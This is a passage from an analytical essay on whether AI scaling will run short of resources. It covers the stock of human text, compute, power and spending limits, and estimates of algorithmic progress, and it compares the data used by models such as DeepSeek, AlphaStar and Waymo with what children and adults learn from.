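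The stock of text grows by at most 10 per cent a year, while the largest training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. If both trends continue, a single training run will use the entire stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. This will happen about a year earlier if developers keep training models on more text than is compute-optimal.

By late 2026 this forecast looked reasonable. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a twelfth of the effective stock, and a training set that grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from that size would match the stock in just under three years, in 2029. The leading American companies don't publish the size of their training sets and may be closer to the limit.

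If Cotra's neural-network anchors are right, her brain-sized model would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. That is 15 times the effective stock of public text and about twice Villalobos and colleagues' estimate for the whole web, including the parts that search engines can't reach. So premise 3 may well be true of human-written text, but it doesn't follow that it is true of data in general.

### Where else data can come from

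Some obvious sources of extra data would add little. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media holds about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens and messaging apps hold about the same, but using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also gravely violate users' privacy, and competing companies own different parts of the data. They convert the web's images and videos to about 1,650 trillion tokens, which they don't think would prevent a shortage either.

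Developers could also pay people to write. If ten million people typed 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, they would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Experts cost more. If they charge $100 an hour, $1 billion buys ten million hours of their time. They could type about 24 billion words in those hours, roughly a thousandth of what DeepSeek's model trained on. Paid experts therefore can't replace the web as a source of text for pretraining.

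Synthetic data, which models produce themselves, is far more plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on the output of other models can lose the variety of human text and produce less realistic output. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best when a program can check it. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for instance, learned entirely from synthetic attempts at geometry problems. Such checks add information that the model lacked by showing which attempts were right.

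The same principle explains why reinforcement-learning environments matter so much for supply. An environment is a program in which a model can act, such as a copy of a company's software with tests that score any change the model makes. A developer can run as many attempts in it as the budget allows, so more compute can partly make up for a shortage of data. Environments also make better use of experts' time. If a task and its marking scheme take an expert ten hours to write, the same $1 billion buys a million tasks, and a model can attempt each one thousands of times.

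This works less well when nobody can write a reliable test. It is easy to check whether a program runs, but much harder to check whether advice was wise or a research question worth asking. Villalobos and colleagues considered it unclear whether synthetic data would be useful in such areas, though they still expected, mostly on the basis of qualitative arguments, that developers would overcome the shortage of text. The concepts that are hardest to supply data for may therefore be those that are both rare in text and hard to check, and estimates of the total number of tokens don't show how many such concepts there are.

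### Power, chips and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be possible by 2030. That is 400 times Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Electricity supply is likely to limit developers first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity.

Time also limits the size of training runs. Training updates the parameters many times in sequence, and each update has to finish before the next can start. Signals take time to pass between chips and through the network's layers, so adding chips can't shorten an update beyond a certain point. Developers can process more data in each update, but past some point the extra data stops helping. Epoch AI estimates that with current designs this delay caps runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. That is well above the lifetime anchor and roughly level with the short-horizon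 anchor, but too low to reach the other four.

To get from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in five years, the largest training run has to grow about 3.3-fold each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had grown about that fast since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year. The largest runs can outgrow total supply for a while by taking a bigger share of it, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025.

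AI companies can't keep giving training a larger share of their computing power for long, especially as customers want the same chips. According to Epoch AI, demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In a study of electricity demand, Epoch also found that AI power use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. With that split, even a company that stopped doing everything else could only about triple the power it uses for training.

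Money is the other constraint. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Starting from the 2020 price, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then cost about $125 billion in 2030. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $125 billion run is therefore conceivable for a company of that size. But Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and it has to slow down before long, because four more years at that rate would bring it to about $10 trillion a year, around a third of the American economy.

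Forecasters disagree about when scaling will slow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that current trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could feasibly continue until 2030. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, about when natural text runs out. An amount of scaling that recently took about six years would then take 20 to 25. The essay adds that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities that pretraining has already created, in which case it could not make up for the lack of new text. If the essay is right, a method that has not reached human level by about 2030 might take decades to get there through scale alone.

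### How fast the requirement falls

Cotra's anchors are all estimates of how much compute training would take with 2020 methods. Better methods reduce that amount every year, but estimates of the rate differ enormously.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a study of image recognition. Matching the 2012 network AlexNet took about 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, about 30 per cent a year, because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at a system that nobody has built. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) used a different set of image-recognition results and estimated that three years of better algorithms gave the same gain as ten times the compute. For language models, Villalobos and colleagues cite an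 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, with a range from about 1.3-fold to 6.3-fold. Astral Codex Ten uses a later figure of threefold, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate was sixfold.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Astral Codex Ten reports that the apparent rate can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task. Thompson and colleagues also cautioned that efficiency gains may help more with results that are already possible than with new ones, and that researchers may need more compute to find better algorithms.

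The table below converts two training runs into 2020 terms, by multiplying their compute by the assumed gain in efficiency since then.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Grok 4 (2025) in 2020 terms | A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (2030) in 2020 terms | Cotra's medians that the 2030 run would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra | 2 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10³⁰ | Lifetime |
| 2.2-fold | Thompson and colleagues | 2 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10³² | Lifetime, short horizon |
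| 2.5-fold | Villalobos and colleagues | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³³ | Lifetime, short horizon |
| 3-fold | Astral Codex Ten | 10²⁹ | 10³⁴ | Lifetime, short horizon, genome |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁷ | All except long horizon and evolution |

The result differs by a factor of about four million depending on the assumed rate, even with the same computers in 2030. This matters far more than whether the largest run is two or three times smaller than expected. Grok 4 had already passed even Cotra's adjusted lifetime estimate at all but the lowest rate, which is further evidence that the lifetime anchor is too low for current methods.

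The calculation assumes that efficiency gains measured on photographs or language benchmarks also apply to whatever else a human-level system has to learn, and that they continue for ten years. Cotra capped efficiency gains because she didn't expect them to continue indefinitely. Methods that save compute also don't necessarily save data. Villalobos and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of the progress in efficiency comes from learning more from the same text, so there might be enough compute to train a brain-sized model but not enough text.

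The price of using a trained model is also falling. Epoch AI estimates that it drops by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year for a fixed level of ability. Some of this drop comes from hardware better suited to running models. Epoch AI found that in one year the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

### Earlier forecasts that resources would run out

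Thompson and colleagues made the best-known forecast that deep learning would become too expensive. In theory, error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes at least four times the data. They argued that the number of parameters has to grow at least as fast as the data, which brings the minimum increase in compute to 16 times. They then collected 1,058 research papers and found that the compute used in practice had grown much faster than this minimum. On ImageNet, it had grown with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 500 times the compute, with a wide margin of error from about 130 to 15,000 times. They concluded that progress along these lines was rapidly becoming unsustainable.

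Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) projected in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* that the best systems would reach a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet by 2025 if the recent trend continued. They estimated that training such a system would take 10²⁸ FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They didn't expect anyone to pay this. They expected researchers either to find more efficient methods or to give up on the problem, in which case progress would slow.

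Google's CoCa model reduced the error rate to 9 per cent in 2022. Nobody used 10²⁸ FLOP to classify photographs, so the prediction that reaching 5 per cent would take that much compute remains untested. Developers were moving to general models, which learn from a wide variety of data and can then handle many tasks. Thompson and colleagues had discussed a version of this idea as a possible way to save compute, but thought its promise was "far from being realized".

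They underestimated how much people would be willing to pay. As evidence that costs were already an obstacle, they noted that OpenAI had spent more than $4 million training GPT-3 and then left a mistake uncorrected because retraining it would have cost too much. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every hour. Their claim that progress would require much more efficient methods has held up better. Developers did find such methods, while also spending far more.

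The forecast for text has also changed. In the first version of their paper, in 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They later estimated around 2028, taking account of findings that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than hand-picked collections, and that models can usefully train on the same text several times. Both findings increased the effective supply, but the new date is only a few years later, and the amount of human text is still limited.

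Cotra's forecast was wrong in the same direction. She expected developers to have enough compute for a transformative model by about 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten, she was about right on spending and the price of computation. But when algorithmic progress is included, developers' effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she expected, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 700 over six years. Most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she wrote at the time was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

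## How much more data do machines use than people?

The effective stock of public text is about 400 trillion tokens, three million times as much language as a child encounters by age 13. Text is scarce only because current methods learn so little from each sentence. How inefficient they are depends on what one counts as data, since a machine uses millions of times as much as a person by some counts and less by others.

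### Counting words

DeepSeek's training data contains 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, which is about 250,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. Other open models use similar amounts. Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 110,000 times a 13-year-old's total, and its Llama 4 Scout trained on 40 trillion, which is about 300,000 times that total.

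In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. He says frontier models use close to a million times as much data. That would require training on nearly 200 trillion tokens, which is possible but well above anything an open developer has reported. By his estimate for people, DeepSeek's model was trained on 165,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in by adulthood.

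Children vary a lot, so Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives a range. At the upper end, the people around a child say about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of 5. A 20-year-old who has also read two or three books a week since childhood may have heard or read 400 million words. At the lower end, a child in a home with little talk hears about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of 5. Frank compared these figures with the models of 2023 and found that the models used 1,000 to 100,000 times as much data. Training sets have grown since then. DeepSeek's model was trained on about 60,000 times as many words as that 20-year-old has heard or read, and four million times as many as the 5-year-old at the lower end has heard.

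Frank points out that a child at the lower end of the range, who has heard much less language than others, can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. If a tenfold difference in words heard doesn't determine whether a child can do this, the number of words is probably not what makes children such good learners.

*Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, includes the widely repeated claim that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that comes to about 1.1 trillion words, which is consistent with the training data of models from a few years ago. A person would need about two million years to get through DeepSeek's training data at the same speed.

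All these ratios are flawed because the two learners end up knowing different things. A large model can answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old can do. Some of the extra data goes toward that breadth. Frank adds that researchers usually test language models on complex reasoning tasks, while they give children simple tasks with a lot of help. He still expects a gap after fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests given to language models despite having encountered far less language.

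Patel gives an example that mostly avoids the problem of breadth. To make a model good at one kind of office work, such as polishing documents, developers hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might attempt a textbook problem once or twice. The model needs far more practice than a person to learn one narrow skill, even though it starts with all the knowledge from pretraining.

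### Counting practice

In a game, the person and the machine practise the same task, so we can compare hours directly. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II. It began by imitating 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each is about 18 years of play. Then it played against versions of itself for 44 days. Twelve training processes each took in roughly 25,000 new steps of play a second, and a step covered about 0.37 seconds of game time:

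12 × 25,000 × 0.37 × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years of play

A person can become competitive in well under a year of play, so the ratio is more than 13,000. But the person also brings a lifetime of experience. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 12 years, and if we count all of that as practice for StarCraft, the ratio falls to about 1,100.

The comparison is less clear-cut for driving. Patel notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. The distance their cars have driven gives a rough check. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for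 Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

The ratios are about 330,000 and 17 million when compared with 20 hours of lessons, and about 80 and 4,000 when compared with the roughly 80,000 hours that a 16-year-old has been awake. By the second measure, Waymo's ratio is below Patel's range, although counting the billions of simulated miles Waymo trains on would raise it. The companies may not train on every mile their cars drive, and their networks have to be small enough to run on a computer in the car, which probably makes them need more data.

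Even a ratio of 80 understates the difference in one respect, because it counts the teenager's whole life, and most of that life had nothing to do with driving. That experience still helped prepare the teenager to drive, though nobody chose it for that purpose. No existing machine learning method could take in 80,000 hours of playing, talking and walking around and then learn to drive safely in another 20.

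Patel gives a similar example from robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to train AI systems to do complex, open-ended tasks with one. This suggests that the arms are good enough for a lot of useful work and that the obstacle is learning to control them.

### What the eyes take in

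Children learn from their senses as well as from words. A child who hears the word "ball" can often see or hold one, whereas a model trained on text has to learn what balls are like from other words. If we count all sensory input, the child may have had more data than the model.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image-recognition networks, made the best-known estimate in slides for a talk at Harvard in 2024. He assumed that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres in total, that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, and that a 4-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. That comes to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A text collection of 10¹³ tokens, at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has received about 57 times as much data. A 12-year-old, with three times the 4-year-old's total, would have received about 170 times as much.

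Several of these numbers need correcting, most of all the amount that each fibre carries. In 2006 Koch and colleagues recorded from nerve cells in guinea-pig retinas responding to natural scenes, and used the recordings to estimate that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. With about a million fibres per eye, that is 10 bits per fibre each second, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so the second eye adds perhaps 20 per cent.

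Text collections for training AI have grown to 40 trillion tokens. Their storage size overstates how much information they contain, because text is predictable. At four characters per token and about one bit of information per character, a token carries about 4 bits of information but takes 16 bits to store.

| | LeCun's figures, extended to age 12 | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Information per fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second |
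| Fibres, after allowing for overlap | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| Time awake | 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds | 2 × 10⁸ seconds |
| Visual input | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits |
| Text collection | 10¹³ tokens × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 4 × 10¹³ tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits |
| Visual input compared with text | 170 times as much | 15 times as much |

The two changes to the text figure happen to cancel out. We can check the 4 bits against the Chinchilla results, where the model's loss of 1.97 per token equals 2.8 bits. With 2.8 bits instead of 4, the child's visual input is 21 times as much as the text. Other senses would add to the child's total. But the estimate only partly allows for repetition, and someone who looks at the same wall for ten minutes learns very little from it after the first few seconds.

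Patel gets a very different result by counting in tokens. He thinks a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, DeepSeek's model has trained on 330 times as much. A total of 100 billion also works out to about 300 tokens per waking second, so each token would have to stand for about 40,000 bits from the eyes. Both counts are defensible. They differ because nobody knows how much of what reaches the eye is useful for learning.

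Blindness is a better test than either calculation. Patel points out that blind and deaf people may lack skills that depend on the missing sense, but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The same is true of deafblind people who have learned a language through touch. If people learned so much from so few words because of a quadrillion bits of visual input, people born blind should need many more words, but they don't.

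This seems to rule out the sheer volume of sensory data as the explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show that sensory experience is unimportant. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks with people who are attending to the same things, and a fairly small amount of such experience might teach the child as much as trillions of words teach a language model. Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. That is less convincing, because signing is a full language and a deaf child of fluent signers may see a great deal of it. Frank's figures for children who hear little speech are safer evidence for the same point.

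### What evolution supplies

Another objection is that evolution trained the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so the comparison counts only the last step, a child's learning. According to Frank, evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects, agents and events at birth, or brains wired to acquire such knowledge very quickly.

The genome limits how much information evolution could have passed on. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record. The whole genome therefore holds about 750 megabytes, only part of which concerns the brain. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which counts a full byte per letter.) DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each, about 2,000 times as much as the whole genome. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and recording one bit about each would take about 17,000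 times the genome's capacity.

So people can't inherit anything like a trained network, but they could inherit a very good way of training one. Patel suggests that evolution found the right settings and loss functions (the signals that guide the brain's learning), while the learning itself happens during life. A short description can be enough for this. Convolution, for example, takes only a few lines of code and lets an image network learn from far fewer examples.

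It makes more sense to compare evolution with AI researchers' search for good architectures and training methods than with pretraining. Counting evolution's experience as human training data would make the human total enormous, since on Cotra's assumptions, animals with neurons have lived through about 10³⁷ seconds between them. But each life adds extremely little information to natural selection, mainly whether the animal left descendants, and all the information selection has accumulated about building a person fits into less than a gigabyte.

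Patel's second reply doesn't depend on the genome. If pretraining on trillions of tokens gives a model what evolution gave people, then a pretrained model should need about as little teaching to learn a new skill as an educated adult does. But developers still need large numbers of experts to train a pretrained model in a new skill, while an adult can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

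This is the best argument that a real gap remains, but it only covers learning that changes the parameters. Through in-context learning, a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, which is quick by human standards. Training a model to do something reliably without such instructions in its context still takes a lot of data.

### What people already know

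Much of what helps an adult with a new task was learned in childhood, not inherited through evolution or picked up from the task itself. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues measured how much this earlier knowledge matters in a simple video game where the player climbs ladders, avoids dangers and collects a key. People start such a game already expecting to control the figure that looks like a person, and expecting spikes to hurt, ladders to be climbable and keys to open doors.

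The researchers made versions of the game that removed these clues but kept the underlying game the same. One replaced the recognisable objects with plain coloured blocks. Others added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made similar things look different or turned the game on its side. When the researchers masked the main clues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising which moves worked.

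The researchers also trained an artificial agent on a smaller, related game. Hiding what the objects were, or which surfaces were usable, barely affected the agent because it had never relied on that knowledge. It did slow down when similar things no longer looked similar.

Prior knowledge therefore gave the human players at least a tenfold advantage. The advantage was probably larger, because even in the hardest version people knew how to control a moving figure and expected objects to persist. But a factor of ten is small compared with the ratios in the thousands for StarCraft. The experiment shows that comparing people with untrained networks is unfair, although it doesn't show that a fair comparison would remove the whole gap.

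### Training a model on a child's share of words

Researchers can also give a model only as many words as a child gets and see what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, is designed to do this. *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set limits of 10 million and 100 million words and invited entrants to try any architecture, training objective or order of material.

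Only some of the text is language a child would hear. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), just 39 per cent of the first collections was plausible input for a child. The 2025 collection has more suitable material: 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles, 15 million from the simplified English Wikipedia and 9 million of adult conversation.

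*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest completed round, which attracted 32 models. Entrants in the larger contest could go through their data only about ten times, because earlier entrants had improved their scores by repeating text dozens or hundreds of times, which no child does. The tests covered grammar, knowledge of everyday facts, keeping track of objects as people move them between boxes, and understanding short passages. Separate tests measured how closely a model resembled people, for example in which words it found hard to predict and how it formed the past tense of invented verbs.

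The number of words a child encounters is nearly enough for a model to learn grammar. The grammar test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, and a model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Some entrants did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens, but they scored below both Llama and people on understanding passages. On the test of everyday knowledge, which also offers two choices, scores stayed between roughly 47 and 58 per cent throughout training, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

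On the language tests, a better method more than made up for having a tenth of the data. A plain copy of GPT-2, a 2019 design, averaged 55.4 after training on 100 million words. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 contest, reached 57.3 with only 10 million words and 63.0 with 100 million. It learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares the second task to guessing a word that one missed in the middle of someone's sentence. Progress may be slowing, though, because no 2025 entrant in the 100-million-word contest beat GPT-BERT.

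The models that scored best on language didn't always behave most like people. In the 10-million-word contest, the entrant with the best language score, 58.3, scored only 8.4 for resemblance to people. The entrant that most resembled people, at 31.5, scored 53.2 on language.

These models lack robust in-context learning, the ability that makes large models useful. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test them with ordinary prompts but found that this ability doesn't emerge from so little data. They cite a finding that the internal mechanism behind it appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 20 to 40 times as much language as a 13-year-old has encountered, a much smaller ratio than 250,000. A model that has just acquired the mechanism is still far from following complicated instructions. But if the basic ability to learn from context takes only tens of times as much language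 as a child encounters, then most of the remaining trillions of tokens must contribute something else, such as rare facts and reliable skills.

Frank told MIT Technology Review in August 2026 that toddlers begin to produce clear sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). This is compatible with the good grammar scores, because picking the better of two sentences is much easier than producing sensible ones. One study in the 2025 round found that models trained on 100 million words were also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as being relevant.

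*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) added a contest in English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that by 6 May 2026 the best English grammar score in that contest was 80.75 per cent, and that a model trained only on French scored 85.97 per cent on a similar test of Quebec French. The two tests contain different sentences, so the French model isn't necessarily better. Both results suggest that, in more than one language, small models can learn most of the grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

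### Adding sight and conversation

If the senses or social life explain why children learn faster, then models given pictures or a conversation partner should do better on the same number of words. So far they mostly haven't. In the BabyLM contest for models that learn from text and images together, no entrant beat the organisers' models in 2024. The only entrant in 2025 scored 26.7 on the visual tests, against 49.7 for the organisers' best model. The contest supplied images in a processed form that is hard to work with, which may partly explain these results. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for a child's experience.

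A 2024 study led by Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake at New York University used data much closer to a child's experience. According to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, a boy called Sam wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings to train a simple network to match still frames with the words people were saying at the time. Nothing in the network was specific to language learning. When it was given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It also recognised many of the objects in new pictures.

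If Sam was awake for 12 hours a day, 61 hours is about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period. A machine can therefore learn some word meanings from very little data, and Lake concluded that current models get more input than they need. Jessica Sullivan, a psychologist who helped to collect the recordings, said the result had changed her mind about whether word learning requires special built-in machinery.

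But the network learned only tens of words, all nouns for things one can see, whereas most 2-year-olds understand about 300 words of various kinds. It was very good at "sand" and "car" and no better than chance at "hand" and "room", which isn't the order in which children learn. People had also written out the speech, so the network, unlike Sam, never had to find the words in a stream of sound. The study is good evidence that a child's view of the world contains enough information to learn the names of common objects. Verbs, sentence structure and abstract ideas might be much harder to learn this way.

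The psychologist Caroline Rowland and her colleagues emphasise conversation as the explanation. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, where she works, their 2025 proposal is that children learn faster because of how they learn, not because of how much information they receive. A child crawls towards a new toy, puts it in her mouth or points at it, and an adult names it. The child is choosing her own training data, and she hears the word when she is most interested in the thing.

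The 2025 BabyLM contest tested a version of this. A small model wrote continuations of stories, and a larger model corrected or scored them. The best entrant averaged 54.4 on the language tests, slightly below a plain GPT-2 trained on 100 million words. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction doesn't yet work as well as ordinary pretraining. Even this result makes the small model look more data-efficient than it was, because some of the permitted teachers had learned from trillions of tokens, which don't count toward the 100-million-word limit.

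This is weak evidence against Rowland's proposal, since a program that marks stories is very unlike a parent, and the small model couldn't explore anything. But the proposal is a framework for explaining what children do, and nobody has yet built a learner that uses it to match a child. Nobody has done this with the other explanations either. Each describes a real advantage that children have, but researchers can't say how much of the gap it accounts for.

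### The ratios compared

The relevant ratio depends on the version of the resource argument. If the concern is the supply of text, word counts matter most, because developers have to find the tokens no matter how much a child sees and touches. If the claim is that current AI is missing an idea, the fairest comparisons include people's earlier experience, which makes the gap between machines and people much smaller. Counts of the bits that reach the eyes are the least useful, because people born blind learn just as well.

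| What is counted | Person | Machine | Machine's total compared with the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read by age 13 | 100 million words | DeepSeek: 25 trillion words | 250,000 times |
| Language up to adulthood, Patel | 200 million tokens | DeepSeek: 33 trillion tokens | 165,000 times |
| Language, keen reader aged 20, Frank | 400 million words | DeepSeek: 25 trillion words | 60,000 times |
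| Language, 5-year-old who hears little, Frank | 6 million words | DeepSeek: 25 trillion words | 4 million times |
| Language before in-context learning begins | At most 130 million tokens | 2.5 to 5 billion tokens | At least 20 to 40 times |
| All senses, in tokens, Patel | About 100 billion tokens | DeepSeek: 33 trillion tokens | 330 times |
| Visual input by age 12, LeCun's figures | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of text | 1/170 |
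| Visual input by age 12, corrected figures | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of text | 1/15 |
| StarCraft, practice only | Under a year | AlphaStar: 13,300 years | Over 13,000 times |
| StarCraft, with all waking life to age 20 | 12 years | AlphaStar: 13,300 years | 1,100 times |
| Driving, lessons only | 20 hours | Waymo: 7 million hours; Tesla: 330 million | 330,000 times; 17 million times |
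| Driving, with all waking life to age 16 | 80,000 hours | Waymo: 7 million hours; Tesla: 330 million | 80 times; 4,000 times |

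## Can larger models or better training close the gap?

The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, while *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the largest current models at about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, the brain is 20 to 30 times larger. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with a thousand to a billion parameters and found that the larger ones needed less text to reach the same loss. People might therefore learn from so little data simply because their networks are so large, in which case developers could catch up by building larger models.

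Equating synapses with parameters is a guess. In 2021 Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, which suggests that the brain is comparable to a larger model than its synapse count implies. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's way of learning might apply to AI, replies that much of this detail may have nothing to do with thinking. He compares the neuron to a transistor, which engineers describe with a 22-parameter model even though it only acts as a switch in a computer.

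For self-driving cars, size may explain a good part of the gap. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A human driver's brain has at least 3,000 times as many synapses. Large language models run in data centres and don't face this limit, so for them the question is how much less data a larger model would need.

### What unlimited size would save

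Patel answers by imagining an infinitely large model. The Chinchilla formula calculates total loss by adding a size term and a data term to the irreducible loss. With infinitely many parameters, the size term disappears, so the data term can be larger without raising the total loss. The data term grows as the amount of data shrinks, so the model can reach the same loss with less data. The saving can be calculated in four steps.

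1. In a compute-optimal model, moving a little compute from parameters to data, or the other way, doesn't change the loss. One per cent more parameters cuts the size term by about α per cent, and one per cent more data cuts the data term by about β per cent. These cuts have to be equal, so α times the size term equals β times the data term.
2. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the reducible loss is (1 + β/α) times the data term.
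3. When the size term disappears, the data term can grow by a factor of (1 + β/α) and leave the loss unchanged.
4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so D can shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

This factor is about 8.5 with the published Chinchilla exponents and about 7 with the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues. Patel rounds it to 10 and compares it with his estimate that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, which models can't reach by adding parameters.

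A large but finite model could get most of this saving. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts that an infinitely large model would reach the same loss with about 190 billion tokens, and a model with 100 trillion parameters would need about 210 billion. If the formula is right, making a model larger stops saving much data well before the model is as large as a brain.

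Patel's factor applies only to compute-optimal models, and DeepSeek trained its largest model on far more text than is compute-optimal for the 49 billion parameters it uses for each token. The formula implies that a compute-optimal model with about 170 billion parameters would reach the same loss with 3 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion. An infinitely large model would need 430 billion tokens, a 77-fold saving, which is much more than Patel allows. But DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, and counting all of them reduces the saving to about 8-fold. The right figure is probably in between, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models that use all their parameters for every token. Even 430 billion tokens is over 3,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old has encountered.

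### Very large models with very little data

This derivation relies on a formula in which size and data act independently. However many parameters a model has, extra data lowers its loss by the same amount. Kaplan and colleagues had used a different formula two years earlier:

L = [(6.4 × 10¹³/N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³/D]^0.103

Here the size and data parts are raised to a power together, so the effect of extra data depends on model size. As N goes to infinity, only the data part remains, and the possible saving is one plus the ratio of the size part to the data part. The table compares the savings under both formulas.

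| Model to match | Data saving with infinite size, Chinchilla formula (corrected) | Data saving with infinite size, Kaplan's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 7 times | 13 times |
| DeepSeek, counting the parameters in use | 77 times | 370 times |
| DeepSeek, counting all parameters | 8 times | 29 times |

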